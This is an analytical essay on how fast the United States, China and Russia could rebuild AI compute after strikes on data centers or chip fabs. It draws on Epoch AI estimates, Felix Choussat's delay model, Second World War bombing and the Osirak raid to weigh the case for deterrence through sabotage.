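Once the first data hall is ready, a state can install chips quickly. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how long four American sites took to go from no working compute to about half a million H100-equivalents. The dates are approximate because they depend on when a satellite image or document appeared.

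| Site | Last date with no working compute | Later estimate, in H100-equivalents | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | January 2026 | 450,000 in April 2026 | under 3 months |
| Meta, Prometheus | September 2025 | 490,000 in March 2026 | about 6 months |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | September 2025 | 560,000 in April 2026 | about 7 months |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | June 2025 | 510,000 in May 2026 | about 11 months |

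After a strike, a state's best asset would be the data centers it already had under construction. It could install new chips there without first clearing wreckage. Building on empty land would take even a fast builder one to two years.

Replacements also outperform the chips they replace. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers has improved 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, about 39,000 new chips could match 100,000 two-year-old chips. The owner would need fewer racks and probably less power than before the attack.

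### The arithmetic of recovery

New chips are the only source of recovery that can give a state more compute than it had before the strike. To calculate their effect, let S be the state's stock of compute on the day of the strike, T the number of months that stock takes to double, and f the fraction the strike destroys.

1. Without a strike, the stock after t months would be S·2^(t/T). Deliveries over those months therefore add S·2^(t/T) − S.
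2. The strike removes f·S, and deliveries continue as planned. The stock after t months is then S·(2^(t/T) − f).
3. The state is back at S when 2^(t/T) = 1 + f, which happens after T·log₂(1 + f) months.
4. The lag L is how many months the state is behind its old path, so S·2^((t − L)/T) = S·(2^(t/T) − f). Solving for L gives T·log₂(1/(1 − f·2^(−t/T))).

If the state's compute stock doubles every seven months (T = 7) and a strike destroys 90% of it (f = 0.9), the state regains its old stock after about 6.5 months. Its lag is 23 months at first, the time a tenfold increase takes at that doubling rate, but only about three months a year after the strike.

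Epoch AI's finding that installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 gives the older estimate of its doubling time, seven months. Growth has since slowed. The stock tripled in 2025, doubling about every 7.6 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled in 8.7 months. Quarterly chip sales double about every nine months. If they keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so nine months is the best guide to the next year or two.

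With T = 9, the formulas give these results:

| Share of compute destroyed | Months to regain the old stock | Lag just after the strike | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.4 | 2.9 months | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 percent | 5.3 | 9.0 months | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 90 percent | 8.3 | 29.9 months | 10.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

Even a strike that destroyed a state's entire stock of compute would leave it only 6.6 months behind after a year, because the loss is fixed while the state's compute keeps growing.

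An attacker who destroyed the five largest American sites would achieve roughly the result in the top row. Achieving the result in the bottom row could require destroying hundreds of sites.

The calculation assumes steady growth, enough buildings and power for the new chips, and no chips wearing out. The last assumption matters least. If the stock doubles every nine months, chips more than three years old make up only about 6 percent of it, so retiring them all would hardly change the result.

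The growth rate of the compute stock matters more. If the stock doubled every 12 months instead of every nine, a state that lost 90 percent of its compute would be ten months behind after a year instead of six. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is still slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips.

### If deliveries stop or shrink

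If the strike also cut off the supply of new chips, the state's compute would stay at its post-attack level while the level it would have reached without the attack kept rising. With a doubling time of 9 months (T = 9) and 90% of compute destroyed (f = 0.9), the lag would be 30 months on the first day and 42 months after a year.

Deliveries would continue for a while after the fabs stopped. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were working, depending on how long installation takes. The rest had yet to be delivered or installed. If three months of deliveries were already on the way, the lag would fall from 30 months to about 16 before it started growing.

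Even a temporary halt in production leaves a lasting gap. If deliveries stopped for a year and then resumed at the rate they had reached before, the state's compute would be a year behind its earlier growth path, and it would not catch up unless it grew faster than before. A year after deliveries resumed, the destroyed chips would add about six months to that lag, for a total of about 18, but their share would fade. Rebuilding Taiwan's leading-edge fabs would probably take five years or more, so the lasting lag could be much longer.

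A partial cut in new chips has a similar effect. If the state lost 90 percent of its stock and then received only half the planned chips, it would need about 13 months to regain its old level instead of eight. It would be 14 months behind after a year, and the lag would never drop below nine months. An attacker might cause such a cut without hitting any fabs, by destroying unfinished data centers or scaring off their funders.

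### Investors, workers and power

Private companies pay for most of the buildup, and they increasingly depend on outside money. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) quotes David Pan of the rating agency Moody's as saying that roughly $650 billion of American AI investment this year is based on the assumption that the supply chain stays intact. Commercial property insurance normally excludes acts of war, so after a strike, owners could have to rebuild without an insurance payout.

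The Gulf is the only real test of how investors react to an attack, and so far they seem cautious but not scared off. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity when Iran attacked, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects a lasting slowdown there as money moves to places that are safer and easier to insure. But the Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states will press on because AI is too central to their economic plans to give up. The first gigawatt of the UAE's large campus is still going ahead.

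Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out that the United States could eventually absorb data centers that companies no longer wanted to build elsewhere. The world's total compute would keep growing, but this would not help the country that had lost the data centers. If the United States were the target, investors would have nowhere of similar size to go, and some would probably wait until the danger had passed.

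A government could then step in. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, about half of what the country spends on defense. A government that believed its security depended on AI could afford that for several years. The delay would come from legislators and officials having to replace private decisions with public ones, which might well take months.

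Money can replace equipment more easily than workers. A strike on a data center would probably spare the researchers, but rebuilding needs electricians, pipefitters and network technicians, some of whom might refuse to work at a site that could be hit again. Such refusals need not stop reconstruction, since Ukrainian crews have repaired power stations under fire for years. However, people defending their homes from an invasion may accept more danger than contractors on a commercial building site.

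Power would be a smaller problem for the United States and China than for anyone else. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States and 2.5 percent in China. It is about 25 percent of Japan's supply, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. A middle-sized country that lost a large AI industry would struggle to power a replacement.

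The local grid connection may be harder to get than the electricity. Archdesk, which sells construction software, cites estimates that a new 50-megawatt data center would wait about eight years for a connection in London and ten in Amsterdam. An owner there would do much better to rebuild on the old site if its substation had survived. According to the same article, the research firm Sightline Climate found that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 were under active construction.

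The doubling time already partly accounts for such delays, because it is based on chips that companies bought while many projects were running late. A strike would worsen the shortage of buildings, though. Owners would need space for both their planned chips and any surviving chips they wanted to move, and the attacker might also be damaging sites under construction.

### The United States

The United States could probably rebuild its compute quickly because it has received 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, its companies design almost all of the leading chips, and its government can restrict where those companies sell them.

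Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That averages 1.9 million a month, more than all of Colossus 2. Google's chips add many more. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. If the United States gets 72 percent of Nvidia's output, it receives as much compute from Nvidia about every six weeks as China had in total at the end of 2025.

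After a strike, Washington could also redirect chips meant for foreign buyers. If it had lost nine-tenths of its stock, taking all new chips instead of 72 percent of them would cut the time needed to rebuild from 8.3 months to about 6.5. Much of the loss would fall on its allies, including Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips and their memory and might object.

Rebuilding is vulnerable to disruption because nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan. If China stopped TSMC's production, most of the chips already installed would keep working for several years because they are fairly new. If the American stock doubles every nine months, about 60 percent of it arrived in the past year.

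### China

China would recover much more slowly from the same proportional loss. It had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a strike destroyed 90 percent, Huawei would need about two years to replace the lost compute at its 2026 production rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents a year. Smaller Chinese manufacturers would shorten that time somewhat.

Huawei may not be able to keep up even that rate. It still relies partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or bought through smugglers. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips it expects Huawei to produce in 2026 to leftover stock and memory smuggled in 2025, and assumes this supply will then be used up. Chinese memory makers are expanding, but from a low base.

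DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia shows how tight China's supply of AI chips is. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for the site, mainly to serve users, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s, a twentieth of Colossus 2's compute. That order would still take about half of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site is designed for about a gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. China can find the land and power for such projects but may not have enough chips.

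Imports could make up the loss if the United States allowed them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs as many calculations as an H100, so three million would also exceed China's entire stock at the end of 2025. If the United States had ordered the strike, however, it would be very unlikely to sell the replacements. Smugglers brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but that took years, and American officials would be watching much more closely after a strike.

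China's quickest way to replace lost compute would be to rent it abroad. Third countries have between two-thirds and nearly twice as much compute as China. One site in southern Malaysia was due to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, a quarter of what China had at the end of 2025. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent such compute, with some restrictions on who can use it and for what, according to Epoch AI. But Washington could change those rules within days, and American companies own much of the hardware.

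A strike on Chinese data centers would have a more lasting effect than one on American data centers. China would lose a smaller share of the world's compute, but that compute would be much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. The estimate covers all kinds of chips, so it is a better guide to the wider economic damage from a conflict than to the time needed to rebuild AI clusters.

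### Russia

Russia does not produce leading AI chips, and sanctions stop Western companies from selling them to it. Its legal deliveries are close to zero, so the lag from losing a cluster would grow every month.

Russia's losses would be small in absolute terms. The three Yandex supercomputers together equal perhaps one or two thousand H100s, and smugglers brought several hundred times as much compute into China. Russia might therefore replace a supercomputer of this size on the black market within months if it was willing to pay, though Russian specialists feared it could take years.

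Replacing those machines would restore Russia's ability to train modest models for its own use, but it would not bring Russia closer to the frontier, where the largest cluster is about a thousand times as powerful. To catch up, Russia would need hundreds of thousands of chips. Smugglers would find that many much harder to hide, and only China could plausibly supply them, though it would need the chips itself.

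## How much time would a strike buy?

Destroying most of a rival's data centers would probably delay its AI development by less than a year if new chips kept arriving. Cutting off the chip supply as well could extend the delay to between one and five years. Holding back a determined rival for longer would take repeated attacks. These estimates depend on guesses about how fast AI software will improve. Past attacks on factories and weapons programs also suggest that the victim's response matters at least as much as the damage.

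### Lost compute and lost progress

A developer that lost 90% of its chips would still be far ahead of where it was when it last had so few, because the surviving chips would run today's algorithms and its researchers would remember which experiments had worked. It could also resume using its best model almost immediately, since any surviving site can serve a finished model. The strike would mainly slow its work on the next one.

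Effective compute is the computing power of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An attack reduces the computing power, but the algorithms keep improving as long as researchers have chips for experiments.

Suppose that chips and algorithms each improve 2.6-fold a year, which is how fast the world's compute capacity has recently grown, and that a dangerous model becomes possible once effective compute reaches a certain level. The table shows how long each of three kinds of attack would delay that model, assuming that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after the attack.

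| Time to the model without an attack | 90 percent of chips destroyed, deliveries continue | No chips destroyed, deliveries stop for good | 90 percent destroyed and deliveries stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months late | 3 months late | 2 years 8 months late |
| 1 year | 2 months late | 1 year late | 3 years 5 months late |
| 3 years | less than a month late | 3 years late | 5 years 5 months late |

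If the rival's model is three years away, destroying installed chips causes little delay, because most of the compute that will train it doesn't exist yet. If the model is three months away, cutting off new chips achieves little, because the rival already has nearly all the chips it needs. Causing a long delay at every stage requires both destroying installed chips and cutting off new ones.

These estimates understate the delay if the attack destroys chips, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and algorithms would improve more slowly. Suppose algorithmic work stopped completely until the rival had replaced the lost chips, which would take about eight months if deliveries continued. A model that was a year away would still arrive only a little under six months late.

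The delays in the last column depend much more on how fast algorithms improve. If an attack with a year to go destroys 90 percent of the chips and the rival gets no new ones, the delay is almost three and a half years. It rises to nearly eight years if the chip shortage slows algorithmic progress to 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms were instead improving 6.8-fold a year both before and after the attack, the delay would be about 20 months.

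*Against racing to AGI* argues that gains in algorithms, hardware and distributed training don't depend on big clusters in known places, so developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centers. This is right about algorithms that researchers have already found. But better hardware has to be made in a fab, and finding new algorithms takes many experiments, which use much of a developer's compute. Passing today's frontier may also matter little by then if the attacker's own developers are far beyond it.

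### A model of strikes on compute

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the delay is a model by Felix Choussat, which appeared by May 2026. Delaney mentored him on the project, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Choussat also notes that his views predate, and do not represent, those of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choussat sets a target, the effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI. He takes his targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they include an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and superintelligence.
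2. He projects how much compute the United States and China will have, using a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's lists of clusters and data centers. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute and falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike, because he expects the United States to close off some of its legal imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. He uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to work out how quickly algorithms improve with a given amount of compute.
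4. He removes some of the compute, recalculates when the country reaches the target, and counts the difference as the delay.

He ran this for several kinds of strike, varying the share of compute destroyed.

| Target of the strike | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 50 to 90 percent of the country's compute, once | Very little delay |
| Supply chain | The fabs of TSMC and China's SMIC | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
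| Both | Data centers and fabs, once | A similar peak delay that fades more slowly as the target gets closer |
| Both, repeatedly | 90 percent of compute at first, then 90 percent of the new compute each month | The longest delay |

Overall, Choussat estimates that attacks on compute would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In his model, no strike in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. That limit is a little lower than the simplified calculation gives for destroying 90 percent of the chips and stopping deliveries with a year to go, even though his longest campaign also includes continued bombing. This is probably because software progress in his model speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

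Choussat expects that an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets even on a conservative count, and that some might take several hits each. This is consistent with the estimate that 18 to 70 sites hold half of American compute, though a strike on 90 percent of the total would involve many more sites.

The supply chain has fewer targets. Choussat says there are ten or fewer leading fabs and advanced packaging plants, and he expects that losing them would cut new compute by more than 90 percent for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were left intact. But striking them works best while AI is still immature, before the rival has installed most of the compute it needs.

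### What happens if one developer gets the surviving chips

Choussat also considered what would happen if a government took over its country's compute after a strike. He assumed the government would give 90% of the surviving chips, and of all later deliveries, to the leading developer to use only for AI research and development. Under these assumptions, the delay from a strike on both data centers and fabs nearly disappeared.

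OpenAI had about 15 percent of American compute at the end of 2025, if all its chips were in the United States. Choussat assumes that the leading developer uses 37 percent of its compute to serve customers, which would leave OpenAI's research with about 9 percent of the country's compute. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the national total and OpenAI then received nine-tenths of the rest for research, it would have about as much research compute as before.

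In practice OpenAI would do worse than this, because some of the chips would not be suitable for large training runs. A leading developer that already held half the country's compute would also have much less to gain.

A weak attack could even leave the target better off. Choussat suggests that if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, Washington might respond by giving the leading American developer more compute than it would otherwise have had. That gain would last until the shortage of new chips outweighed it, which could take a year or more.

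### Self-accelerating software

Choussat concludes that force can only delay superintelligence. He says this holds as long as there is an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Nobody has observed such a process in full, and guesses about its speed vary widely.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives one of the higher guesses. Its median estimate is that effective compute would grow about a million-fold in the first year after AI systems fully automated the research at a leading company, or tenfold every two months. If a strike did not slow that growth, a developer that lost 90 percent of its chips could make up for the loss in two months. If research slowed in proportion to the chips, the million-fold gain would take ten years.

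The truth should lie between these extremes, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, for example, losing 90 percent of the chips makes research about three times slower, so a year's progress takes a little over three years. Choussat's model also has diminishing returns, so each further loss does more harm as the attacker nears total destruction.

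Automating AI research could make a strike more effective. Today a developer's human researchers would survive the loss of its data centers. Once AI systems did most of the research, destroying the developer's chips would also remove most of its research workforce. This would slow the developer just when its rivals had most reason to fear it, though it could copy its AI researchers to any new chips within hours.

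If self-acceleration turns out to be weak, force looks more effective. Algorithms would improve steadily, the defender would depend more on new chips, and an attacker who kept destroying those chips might hold the defender back for many years. But slower progress would also frighten rivals less and give them more time to catch up or negotiate.

### A defender that keeps racing

The model assumes that the defender keeps to its original building schedule whatever it costs. Choussat acknowledges that attacks would probably scare off private investors and insurers, and that his figures assume a government would cover the shortfall. If no one covered it, the delay could be much longer than five years, and the model gives no upper bound.

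Governments have responded differently to attacks. Russia has pressed refinery owners to keep repairing what Ukraine bombs, whereas Iran had made no visible attempt to rebuild its nuclear sites by October 2026. An American government that believed superintelligence was a year away would have a strong reason to keep going. A government less convinced might decide that an AI project wasn't worth a war, and its voters might well agree.

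Choussat also assumes that the attacker hits its chosen share of the compute, however many targets that takes. This sets aside most of the problems of finding sites, reaching them and judging the damage. If a strike misses some large clusters, his figures are an upper limit on the delay.

### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

In 1943 the United States tried to cripple German industry by bombing the factories that made its ball bearings, which nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine needs. About half of the country's ball bearings came from factories in and around the town of Schweinfurt, which American bombers attacked in August and again in October. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German records after the war, output at Schweinfurt in September was 35 percent of its level before the first raid.

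The attackers lost 36 bombers over Schweinfurt in August and about 60 in October. They couldn't sustain such losses, so they stayed away for four months. Meanwhile, Germany appointed an official with first claim on workers and materials, dispersed production, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings and drew on its stocks. The bombs had damaged machine tools much less than buildings. Despite further raids, output had returned to its pre-raid level by autumn 1944, and the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

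Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that arms production would have stopped within four months if the Allies had attacked all the ball-bearing factories repeatedly. Memoirs are weak evidence for what might have happened, but the later campaign against Germany's synthetic fuel plants also suggests that repeated attacks matter.

Those attacks began in May 1944, when American fighters could escort bombers deep into Germany. The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairing and dispersing the fuel industry, so the bombers had to return repeatedly. They attacked the largest plant, Leuna, 22 times over a year, in more than 6,500 flights. Leuna averaged 9 percent of its capacity in that time, about what the attacker achieves in Choussat's scenario of continued destruction. The United States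 could keep this up only because it was already fighting a total war and had won control of the air.

AI chips are more delicate than the machine tools in Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants. But an AI developer that still received chips would soon have more computing power than before the strike, whereas Germany could at best restore what it had lost, and the same is true of Russia and its refineries.

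### Osirak and Iraq's secret program

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

Scholars disagree about how Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor affected Iraq's prospects of getting a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources to conclude that Iraq had no determined weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. The reactor would have been a poor way to make bomb material in secret, since French engineers and international inspectors had access to it. But enriching uranium, which Iraq turned to next, was harder and slower. So the raid closed one path to a bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another.

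Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention that September to run the new program. By one widely cited account, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq worked on several methods of enrichment at once, and most of this work was unknown to other countries. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20. Iraq still had no bomb, and its defeat in that war and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

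Iraq went ten years without a weapon, as defenders of the raid can point out, but nobody knows how long it would have taken with the reactor intact. The record therefore doesn't show how much the raid delayed Iraq, if at all. There is better evidence that the secret program grew.

The strike that came closest to complete success was Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in September 2007. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Syria cleared away the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it tried again. Syria depended on foreign help and had no large nuclear industry, while Iraq had money, scientists and a ruler who refused to give up. The United States and China are more like Iraq, and have far greater resources than Iraq or Syria had.

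A strike on AI infrastructure might have a similar effect on the target's motives. Private companies with customers and investors run most frontier development today, and much of it is visible from outside. After an attack, the government might take over the work, move it into protected or secret sites and direct it toward weapons. The strike would then have delayed the rival by a few months but left it with a larger and less visible project.

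### Can the threat of sabotage hold back AI?

A threat can deter a rival by persuading it that its project would fail (deterrence by denial) or that going ahead would do it more harm than good, even if the project succeeded (deterrence by punishment). The evidence on delay weakens the case for denial, because a great power that kept racing would probably reach its goal a few years late at worst. Punishment doesn't depend on how fast a rival can replace its chips. A country might give up its bid for superintelligence because it feared a war, just as it might give in to a threat against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

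Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states would probably make such threats whatever outside analysts recommend. They think governments should therefore try to make this behavior predictable, with measures to keep it from leading to war. A delay of a few years would be useful for their purpose, which is only to gain time for a verified agreement. They also hope the threat would make an attack unnecessary.

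The strategy needs a trigger that both sides recognize. Nuclear deterrence has one, since nobody could mistake a nuclear attack on a city for anything else. But an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and its own developers may disagree about how close it is. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the race could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly argues that MAIM as first proposed does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, because states have no clear red lines that a rival could observe early enough to act on.

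The long delays in Choussat's model make this problem worse, because an attacker gains the most time by striking the supply chain early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. If it waits for proof, it has to bomb dozens of sites on the rival's territory for a shorter delay. Choussat thinks a small strike is the most politically plausible, since the attacker could present it as limited and offer to negotiate, but it would achieve little.

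China would be in a particularly weak position. The United States has five to seven times as much compute, so China would have to destroy 80 to 86 percent of American compute to draw level. If chip deliveries continued, the United States would regain most of its compute within about six months. Attacking the fabs in Taiwan would have a longer-lasting effect but would also cut off China's own supply of Nvidia chips. Choussat considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible and expects American retaliation to leave China further behind than before.

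Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims: China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would therefore attack American AI projects or threaten to, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He distinguishes the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that states try to bring it about so that the two countries develop AI slowly together. He gives such pressure about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI by six months or more. It is therefore unlikely to work, but the chance is high enough that either government could reasonably plan for it.

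The strongest reason to doubt the value of the extra time is that the attack would damage relations between the two countries. Choussat argues that an attacker worried about domination would have shown its rival that it was a dangerous enemy, so the rival would be less merciful if it eventually won. An attacker worried about losing control of AI would have pushed the rival to move its work into the military, where safety research might get less attention than weapons. The time would be worth more if the two governments had already agreed on what to do with it, but then they would have less reason to use force.

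Choussat thinks the threat of cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still be enough to deter a rival without missile strikes, but he thinks nobody has measured how well these would work. He also suggests that a nuclear-armed state with no AI industry might threaten both American and Chinese projects. Such a state would have no data centers to lose in retaliation, and even a short delay could give it time to negotiate a share in the outcome.
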